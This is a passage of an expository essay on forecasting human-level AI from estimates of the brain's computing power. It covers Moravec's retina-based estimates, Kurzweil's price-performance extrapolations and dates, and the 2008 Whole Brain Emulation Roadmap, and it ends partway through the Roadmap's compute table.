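# Forecasting AI from the computing power of the brain: Moravec, Kurzweil and the Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap

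## Hans Moravec's estimates, 1974 to 1998

Since the 1970s several researchers have tried to forecast when machines will match human intelligence by estimating how much computing a brain does. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, began making such forecasts in 1974 and kept revising them for three decades. The inventor Ray Kurzweil began publishing his own extrapolations in 1999. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford applied the approach to whole brain emulation. An emulation is a software model, built from a detailed scan of a particular brain, that behaves in essentially the same way as that brain.

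These forecasts take three steps. The forecaster first estimates how fast a computer would have to run to do what a human brain does (the brain-compute estimate). He then extends the past growth of price-performance (the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys) to find the hardware date, the year when brain-equivalent computing becomes available at a stated price. Finally, he assumes that ability follows hardware, which gives the AI date, the year when machines match human abilities. Each step can be wrong even if the earlier ones are right.

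Moravec measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step in a program, such as adding two numbers. Later authors mostly prefer FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, which counts arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. A chip's FLOPS depends on the numerical precision. The two units are not equivalent, but the difference matters little because estimates of the brain's computing power are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

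Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, looked back over his own numbers. The brain figure went up tenfold at each revision.

| Year of estimate | Operations per second | Machine | Hardware date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 (1 million MIPS) | Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars | in about ten years |
| 1988 | 10^13 (10 million MIPS) | $10,000 computer | about 2020 or 2030 |
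| 1998 | 10^14 (100 million MIPS) | $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

That is a recollection, and the documents of the time differ from it in places.

### From switching neurons to the retina

In the early 1970s Moravec was working on computer vision at Stanford. The laboratory's PDP-10, a mainframe of about 1 MIPS, could not do even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

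Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, argued the opposite. He treated a neuron as a switch that is either firing or not firing and can change state once a millisecond. Forty billion neurons, his figure for the human nervous system, can then make 40 × 10^12 changes per second, each worth one bit. For the PDP-10, he estimated how many distinct states it could reach in a second and took the logarithm, which gave at most about 10^7 bits per second. The brain's rate was a few million times higher, which he rounded to a million. A million machines of about 1 MIPS perform 10^12 operations per second, the figure in his 2004 account. He called his assumptions about neurons "not unassailable", and nothing shows that a neuron is a simple switch or that a brain uses every possible change.

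He also made an estimate based on vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, the eye handles about ten images a second, and the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image. So the visual system performs 10,000 whole-image operations per second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He cut this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture. This second method compares a job done by tissue with the same job done by software, and he based all his later estimates on it.

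Moravec estimated in 1976 that $1,000 bought a machine somewhat weaker than the PDP-10, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars. He expected costs to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, after which a million dollars would buy human equivalence. His chart of transistor prices showed only a tenfold fall every five years. He expected the rest of the drop to come from an "explosion" in cheap processors that he saw beginning.

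McCarthy replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that current ideas would give human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and thought that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. He allowed, though, that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase. His best argument used Moravec's own figures, which implied that a PDP-10 should need 160,000 seconds, or under two days, to process one picture fully. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If only speed were missing, someone should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision, slowly, on a single image, but nobody could because the right program was unknown.

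A popular version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), contains the beginnings of an answer. In it, Moravec describes trying to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. His program took several minutes per picture, and he often needed tens of pictures to see whether a change had helped. He could not reasonably try ideas that needed another 10 or 100 times more computing, because runs would have taken days or weeks. On this account, a slow computer could run the right program if somebody had it, but researchers with slow computers would take a very long time to find it. This is a better argument than the switch count, and it makes hardware a limit on the speed of research.

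By the mid-1980s Moravec had given up hope of a crash programme, and he redid the calculation for his book *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated that a computer would need 10^9 operations per second to reproduce the retina's detection of edges and motion, and he scaled that up to 10^13 for the whole brain. In his 2004 account he described scaling by neuron count. This cannot be quite right, because the retina has 10^8 neurons and the brain has 10^11, a ratio of 1,000, which would give only 10^12. When Moravec restated the calculation in *After Life*, he used "a compromise factor of 10,000". This was presumably a compromise between the neuron ratio of 1,000 and the volume ratio of 100,000 that he used later, since 10,000 is midway between them on a logarithmic scale.

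The computer scientist Ralph Merkle did scale by neurons. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), he put the retina at 10^10 additions per second and estimated that the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many neurons, which gave 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second for the brain. The hundredfold spread comes entirely from uncertainty about how many neurons a brain has. Counting signals at synapses, the junctions between neurons, gave him about 10^16, and Kurzweil later used this method.

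The book's hardware dates also differ from the ones Moravec later remembered. In *Mind Children* he expected $10 million supercomputers to reach the necessary 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. The 2030 date follows from the estimates in *After Life* that a typical desk computer was a million times too slow and that the cost of computing fell a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a millionfold improvement takes forty years. On the same trend, a $10,000 machine would arrive about seven years before the $1,000 one, in the early 2020s, so his later memory of "2020 or 2030" is imprecise but close.

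McCarthy read the manuscript for Harvard University Press and recommended publication. In his notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He did not dispute the price curve, but he wanted Moravec to be franker about wishful thinking.

Moravec also gave dates for AI to go with these figures. According to a description of the book listed under Truck and Moravec, machines would reach human equivalence within forty years, in perceiving and acting as well as in reasoning. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) predicted successive generations of robots. The first, in 2000 to 2010, would have roughly the brain power of a reptile. Robots would learn in 2010 to 2020, simulate their surroundings in the 2020s, and reason in 2030 to 2040, by which time they would have most human abilities. He did not expect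 machines that could replace people in every essential task until 2050 or later.

### The calculation of 1998

Moravec's estimate for the brain rose tenfold, to 10^14 instructions per second, only late in this period. *Natural Language Processing* (1996), a conference paper on the complexity of language, still reported his figure as 10 million MIPS (10^13 instructions per second), with the retina at 1,000 MIPS. In 1998 he kept the retina figure but multiplied it by 100,000 instead of 10,000 to estimate the whole brain.

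Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the optic nerve. Each of its million fibres carries a signal about one patch of the image, reporting a difference in brightness across space or over time. That is a million detections per image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each comparable detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

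1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The multiplier does not follow from the dimensions he gave. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 30,000 times as large. The retina is smaller than that, so the ratio must be above 30,000, but he left out the measurement needed to calculate it. The later article *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* uses weight instead, with a figure of 50,000 MIPS per gram of neural tissue. That implies a retina of 0.02 grams and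 a ratio of 75,000 for a 1,500-gram brain. The same article calls the scaling "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

Errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power have little effect on the predicted date when hardware will match it. If computers double in speed every year, as Moravec thought they were doing in the late 1990s, a threefold error moves the date by less than two years and a tenfold error by a little over three.

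Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons achieve together. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows each one 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec thought that was probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a later survey of four ways to make such estimates, covers this one as the functional method, which finds a part of the brain whose job a computer can do and then scales up. The method is relevant to building a machine with human abilities, but much less so to copying a particular brain.

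Moravec checked his estimate in two ways, one of which used memory. Computers had long had about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. If the brain's 100 trillion synapses held a byte each, it would have 100 million megabytes, in line with his estimate of 100 million MIPS. But the byte per synapse was a guess ("lets say"), and the ratio in computers reflects what customers find convenient, so the agreement proves little.

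Moravec also checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position. For chess alone, it was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, which is 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would make him and Deep Blue about equal at chess, as they were.

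Nobody measured Kasparov's efficiency, though. If the brain estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of 1/300 would have fitted the match equally well and sounded just as plausible. Moravec's own figures show how widely efficiency can vary between tasks. He rated human ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, so a brain worth 100 million MIPS does arithmetic with an efficiency under one part in 10^14. The efficiency of chess lies somewhere between those of arithmetic and seeing, but the match with Deep Blue cannot establish where.

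### Why hardware was supposed to set the pace

Moravec thought supercomputers would be powerful enough within a decade, but he did not expect anyone to use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars as an artificial human when "inexpensive original-model humans" were plentiful. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their brains cost about $1,000. Computing speed per dollar had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. A 1997 personal computer ran at about 100 MIPS, and reaching 100 million MIPS would take twenty doublings. That would happen around 2017 at one doubling a year, or around 2027 at one every 18 months. Moravec predicted that the hardware would be available in the 2020s.

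To turn his estimate into a date for AI, Moravec had to explain why fifty years of research had produced so little. He argued that for thirty of those years, the computing power available to AI programs did not grow. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but an individual AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because funding per machine shrank as fast as machines improved. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) traces the fall from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations a few years later. In 1990, he noted, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, though in 1976 he had thought it already bought nearly that much. After 1990 there were no cheaper machines to move to, and the power available to AI programs doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

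Abilities seemed to appear as computers became fast enough to support them. Vision programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a complex grey patch at 10 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. Programs that read print and recognised speech improved over the same years. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years, probably longer than anyone would have waited. Chess programs were an exception because they had kept improving all along, but this supported Moravec's case, since computer companies had always lent chess programmers their fastest machines.

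This is decent evidence that a lack of computing power was holding back machine perception. It is weaker evidence about other abilities, and the vision record stops at 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

Moravec expected computers to match different human skills at different times. He pictured the skills as a landscape and computing power as a flood rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memory were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had covered the lowlands fifty years earlier and had now reached the foothills, and at the present rate it would cover the peaks "within another half century". So the paper itself predicts cheap hardware in the 2020s and computers matching the last human skills around 2050.

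### The commentators of 1998

The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published readers' comments alongside Moravec's replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) challenged the link between computing power and progress in AI. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because those fields seemed limited by computing power. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, meaning how much a program had been told about the world. Progress in vision, speech and chess could track hardware perfectly and still imply nothing about progress on these other problems.

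Moravec answered that the founders of the field had made "a giant mistake" by trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster machines would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but held that computing was "the pacing factor" under the conditions at the time.

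Hanson had also noticed that if computing per researcher drives progress, a funder should, oddly, dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through this with a toy model in which 1,000 researchers, each with a 100 MIPS computer that doubles in power every year, reach full AI in year 20. If seven-eighths of them were dismissed and the rest had eight times the computing, AI could come in year 17. If only ten remained, each with a $10 million machine, the hardware would be ready in year 14. But he did not believe ten people could make the discoveries in time, because discovery takes trial and error and a good deal of luck. If the number of attempts matters as well as the speed of the machine, the hardware date is only the earliest possible date for AI. Hanson replied that the model needed to specify how many trials AI would take and what resources each would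 need, and neither man had those numbers.

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the Oxford report on brain emulation ten years later, doubted that the retina is typical of the brain. The retina is a thin, flat, highly optimised sheet, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. Sandberg also objected to scaling by volume. He wrote that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and so Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But a smaller multiplier gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's 100 million too large rather than too small.

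Sandberg's other calculation gives a figure a hundred times Moravec's. He grouped the cells of the cortex into about 10^8 columns, each linked to about 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS.

Moravec defended using volume on evolutionary grounds. He argued that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron of twice the size, so natural selection should maximise computing per unit of volume. He admitted that the retina could make the estimate too high, if evolution had packed it unusually densely because vision is so important, or too low, if the need to stay thin and transparent had held it back. He rejected counting signals outright because what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it", although his own estimate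 of the 1970s had counted them. The signal count is 10,000 times the lowest neuron-based figure, a difference of about thirteen years at one doubling a year.

The physicist Włodzisław Duch thought the emphasis on speed was misplaced. He recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and not much had come of it. Speed was necessary, he argued, but intelligent machines also needed the right structure, including ways to represent complex knowledge and common sense, and nobody knew how to build that. Moravec replied that no one expects a mouse, whose brain is a thousand times smaller than a man's, to reach human intelligence, yet AI researchers had been working with computers that he estimated were a hundred million times less powerful than the human brain. This explains why early AI failed, but it doesn't answer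 Duch's objection, because it doesn't show that more powerful computers would succeed.

David Villa asked why anyone should wait for a $1,000 machine. If a $20 million machine could nearly match a human mind, one costing $30 or $40 million might surpass it and help design cheaper successors. Moravec thought the project would really cost hundreds of millions, and that nobody with money took the goal seriously. Computing power grows only in proportion to spending but exponentially with time, so he was content to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". That date is close to the one his price curve gives for the hardware, but about thirty years before the flood in his paper covers the last peaks of human ability.

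## Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations, 1999 to 2024

Moravec refused to count signals between neurons because he thought only the final computation mattered. Ray Kurzweil's first estimate counted exactly those signals. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied three round numbers:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (cps).

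A "calculation" here means whatever a connection between two neurons does when it handles one signal, which is a looser unit than an instruction. The multiplication assumes that every connection works at full speed all the time, and Kurzweil called the result "conservatively high". It is 200 times Moravec's estimate of 10^14, which he scaled up from the retina. If computing power doubled every year, it would grow by that factor in under eight years.

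In his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil adopted Moravec's method. He collected three estimates, each scaled up from a different part of the brain. The first was Moravec's. The second came from Lloyd Watts, who modelled hearing and estimated that locating sounds as well as people do would take 10^11 cps. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10^14 cps. The third used a University of Texas simulation of 10^4 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. The simulation needed 10^8 cps, which scales to 10^15 cps for the brain's 10^11 neurons. Kurzweil rounded up to 10^16 cps to be cautious. This was close to his 2001 figure, which he had reached by a different method.

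Kurzweil took the agreement between the three estimates as support for the method. It is some support, but all three brain regions deal with perception or movement, so the estimates don't show how much computation language or planning requires.

The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), has a higher figure as well. This one is for simulating the nonlinearities in every neuron and connection, the ways in which a cell does more than add up its inputs:

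10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 signals per second × 10^3 calculations per signal = 10^19 cps.

Kurzweil thought 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to match human abilities. He thought copying a particular person's memories and personality might need a more detailed simulation.

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, objected that Kurzweil had relied on the neuroscience of 2005 and never updated it. Experiments had since shown, for example, that the connections between neurons process information themselves, whereas older models treated them as passive cables. Dettmers put the requirement at 10^21 FLOPS or more, a figure that *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* disputes. Such discoveries about neurons increase the computing power needed to simulate one faithfully, but they affect Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16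 much less, because a program can do the same job as a piece of tissue without copying its cells.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil needed to project the price of computing to turn the estimate of the brain's computing power into a date. He plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 well-known calculators and computers, starting with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his curve bent upwards because the doubling time was shrinking. Speed per dollar took three years to double from 1910 to 1950, two years from then until 1966, and only one year by 2001.

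Kurzweil explained the curve by what he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that in any evolutionary process, the products of one stage help to build the next, so progress speeds up. A single technology, such as the vacuum tube, follows an S-curve and levels off, but another takes over. Integrated circuits were the fifth computing technology in this series. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits to follow. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that he cherry-picked his examples and left out the many technologies that did not follow the law. That objection weakens the general law more than the computing curve, which can hold even if other technologies don't follow a similar one.

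He also built a small mathematical model. Let V be computing speed per unit cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W), and knowledge grows in proportion to speed, because engineers use computers to design better ones (dW/dt = c₂V). Together these give ordinary exponential growth. To get the upward bend, Kurzweil added N, the resources that go into computing, which themselves grow exponentially (N = c₃e^(c₄t)). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

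dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ e^(c₄t) W, so W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)].

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially. The growth rate rises only because N does, so if spending on computing levelled off, the model would become an ordinary exponential. The model also assumes that new ideas never become harder to find. Kurzweil thought it was conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects, but he did not measure this or whether ideas become harder to find.

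The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century machines has the same shape:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

The ratio 20.40/6.00 is 3.4. For 2023, 3.4^1.23 is 4.505, so the exponent is 6 × 4.505 − 11 = 16.03, and $1,000 should buy about 10^16 cps. For 2026, 3.4^1.26 is 4.674, so the exponent is 17.04, and $1,000 should buy about 10^17 cps. The implied doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to eleven months in 2023.

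The curve is so steep that the brain estimate hardly affects the forecast date. The formula reaches 10^19 cps in 2031 and even Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 in about 2037. Kurzweil wrote that a thousandfold error would delay his forecast by only about eight years.

For 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's projection assumed that computers would mostly do the simple calculations of neural networks (programs loosely modelled on connected neurons), which he counted as at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that this was equivalent to about six years of progress. The effect is visible for 2005, when the formula gives 5 × 10^10 cps, while his book from that year credits the personal computers of the day with "more than" 10^9.

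*The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) dropped the upward curve of Kurzweil's earlier projections and described the trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, with price-performance doubling about every sixteen months. Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. His old formula predicts growth of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, which is twenty times too high by his own figures. At one doubling every sixteen months, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate shifts the forecast by thirteen years instead of eight.

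### The dates: 2019 to 2023, 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil gave several dates for when a $1,000 machine would match the brain's computing power. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the date was 2019. The 2001 essay and the 2005 appendix both list 2023, although he had halved his brain estimate in between, and the essay and the 2005 book also give a date of around 2020. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), an article for Scientific American, he kept "around 2020" and returned to the higher brain estimate of 2 × 10^16 cps.

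The 2005 book explains part of the spread. Kurzweil expected general-purpose personal computers to reach 10^16 cps in 2025. He thought chips designed for one repetitive task could bring that forward by about eight years, and that using idle computers over the internet would help further. His "around 2020" forecast was therefore for $1,000 of computing that could include such chips and borrowed computers, which is easier to achieve than the same power in a $1,000 desktop computer.

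In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which it converses by text so well that people cannot tell it from a human. In 2005 he allowed about a decade for the software to catch up once the hardware was ready. He also has a bet on the date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that he describes as much harder than other versions of the test. In 2024 he kept to 2029 and added that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since instant answers to any mathematical problem would give it away.

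The third date, 2045, is for the Singularity, Kurzweil's name for a change in human capability so deep that people today cannot see past it. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps.
2. The world will then be spending $10^12 a year on computing, so each year will add at least 10^26 cps.
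3. All living human brains together run at about 10^26 cps (10^10 people at 10^16 each). One year's new hardware will therefore match them.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps, and one year's new hardware will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.
5. The change in the early 2030s will not yet be profound enough to count as the Singularity, but the one in the mid-2040s will.

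Step 5 is the weakest. AI Impacts finds it plausible that a billionfold is an upper limit, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened, but sees no reason why the disruption should wait until then. AI Impacts also lists smaller gaps. Kurzweil compares the hardware made in a year with the total stock of brains, when he should use the total stock of hardware, though this matters little if computers last only a few years. He lists advantages that machines have over people, such as accuracy, without showing that machines are better overall. He also argues that software will improve fast without measuring its progress in years.

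Step 4 is also inconsistent with Kurzweil's appendix, in which $1,000 buys 10^26 cps in 2049. For 2045 the formula gives about 2 × 10^24, a fortieth of what the argument requires. A four-year difference is small in a forecast this long, but Kurzweil chose the threshold and applied the price curve loosely, so the 2045 date is much less exact than it looks.

### Copying the brain's software

Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and planned to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. The most direct way was to freeze a brain, slice it very thinly and record every neuron and connection. Scanners outside the skull were also improving. For the finest detail he preferred nanobots, robots the size of blood cells that would travel through the brain's capillaries. He expected nanobots by 2030, which would leave little time to use them in developing the machine he predicted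 for 2029.

Kurzweil also extrapolated to argue that brain scanning and modeling would advance far enough in time. According to his 2005 book, the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, databases of brain scans and models were doubling about as fast, and working models followed soon after the data. He often compared this with the Human Genome Project, which finished on time even though critics had calculated from early sequencing speeds that it would take thousands of years.

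Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in *Technology Review* in 2011. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, their essay describes three ways to get human-level software, which are understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought the first was unlikely by 2045, since it would need a massive acceleration in science, and they expected a "complexity brake" to hold it back. In a passage quoted in Arnold Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that deeper study of a natural system requires ever more specialised knowledge and ever more complicated theories. Because evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for its own task, a scientist who has understood one part cannot simply repeat the result a billion times, as engineers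 can with transistors. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more".

Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, had cited only the 2001 essay and had not answered the book's arguments. The book does contain a reply to the complexity brake, which is that the compressed human genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes, so the brain's initial design cannot be more complicated than that. The brain gets its size by repetition. For example, the genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the brain repeats it billions of times.

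This is a good answer to the claim that every structure needs its own theory, but it does not show that anyone will find the short description by 2029. A compact program can be very hard to work out from its output, and by Kurzweil's own estimate an adult brain contains about a billion times more information than the genome. The genome project is a poor comparison because it was finished once the sequence was complete, while a complete brain scan would still need interpretation. Allen and Greaves offered no measurement of the "complexity brake". AI Impacts concludes that settling the dispute would take better measures of progress in neuroscience.

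By 2024 Kurzweil gave a different account of where AI's software comes from. In *The Singularity is Nearer* he credits the recent advances in AI to neural networks with many layers, which learn from examples. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one-layer network, had suggested adding layers in 1964, but according to Kurzweil, computing was not cheap enough and data not plentiful enough to make this practical until the mid-2010s. This account is closer to Moravec's view that researchers were waiting for hardware than to a plan for reading the software off brain scans, and it corresponds to the third way on Allen and Greaves's list.

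### How his predictions for 2009 and 2019 scored

The 1999 book made many predictions for fixed years, so other people could check them. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised the most careful check. His *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, and together they made 531 assessments. Armstrong gave the predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. He told the volunteers to give ambiguous wording no benefit of the doubt, but to count trivial predictions in full.

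Armstrong found that 42% of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia and free to choose which statements to rate, was harsher. The corresponding figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil had rated himself far higher, judging 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

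Part of the gap comes from how each man divided up the text. Armstrong counted two predictions in the claim that "intelligent roads are in use" for long-distance travel and the remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, but thought the second was trivial. Many of the statements are also likely to be true or false together, and nobody had scored a rival forecaster on the same questions. Armstrong still thought 30% was well above chance, given how specific the predictions were, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

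The predictions for 2019 did much worse. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (Armstrong, 2020) reports that the new assessors found more than half of them strongly wrong. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post who had skimmed the 2019 list noticed that the worst misses concerned hardware and biology, such as computer chips made of carbon nanotubes. Several software predictions, including live captioning and translation of speech, had come true only in the previous few years. The hardware misses are a little surprising, since Kurzweil reasoned from hardware. The results suggest that his general trend was a better guide than his ideas about which technologies would sustain it. They also suggest that his predictions became less accurate the further ahead he looked, which is a reason for caution about those for 2029 and 2045.

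### The lower estimate of 2024

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* but changed the estimate of the brain's computing power on which he had based them. According to a reader's review, *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), he now puts the brain at 10^14 cps, a hundredth of his 2005 figure. The review gives no reason for the change, but it reports his fallback argument that if 10^14 is too low, computers will soon afterwards be powerful enough to simulate even the proteins in every neuron. The new estimate matches Moravec's 1998 figure and the bottom of the range in the 2005 book, so Kurzweil may have dropped the safety margin he added in 2005.

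The revision matters more than it would have on the old curve. Kurzweil told Science Friday that the latest machine on his chart performs 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000. By the new estimate, $1,000 already bought enough computing power to match the brain when the book came out. If price-performance doubles every sixteen months, it would not reach the old estimate until about 2031, two years after the predicted arrival of the machine that was supposed to need that much power.

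## The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap of 2008 and emulation research since

Kurzweil wanted to scan brains to learn how to program machines, but the goal in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) was a software copy of a brain. The report, known as the Roadmap, grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, whose participants included Robin Hanson and Ralph Merkle. It does not predict when AI will arrive. Sandberg and Bostrom thought nobody had a clear measure of how far away AI was, whereas emulation had a well-defined goal and they could at least count what had to be scanned and simulated.

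The Roadmap distinguished an emulation, which reproduces a brain's internal workings, from a simulation, which only has to match the outward results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of progress since the Roadmap, illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

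The Roadmap's plan starts with scanning, in which technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses and estimates how each cell and synapse behaves. Finally, a computer runs the resulting model, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that a brain could be emulated from a complete list of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, without anyone understanding how the brain produces intelligence. This avoids much of the "complexity brake" that Allen and Greaves later described, but researchers still have to discover the rules.

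The plan also depends on scale separation, the assumption that details below some size don't affect what happens on larger scales. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old machine by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits. In a turbulent fluid, however, small eddies alter the whole flow. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such cut-off. They proposed testing for one by emulating small pieces of brain in varying detail and comparing the results with the originals.

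### Levels of detail and the dates they give

The Roadmap adapts a scale of eleven emulation levels that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Level 1 represents the brain as a set of modules, as in classic AI, and level 11 includes quantum interactions between molecules. Finer models need more data and computing power but less understanding of what the brain is doing.

In an informal poll, the consensus was that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes. The poll was small, since the Roadmap names only thirteen participants, and they were already interested in the idea.

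Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it. The last column below shows their supercomputer dates recalculated from their own formula.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOPS | Commodity computers | Supercomputers, as printed | Supercomputers, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
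| 4 | Firing of individual neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

For level 4 they assumed 10^11 neurons with 10^15 connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second. Multiplying by the number of connections gives:

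10^15 connections × 10 operations × 1,000 steps per second = 10^19 FLOPS.

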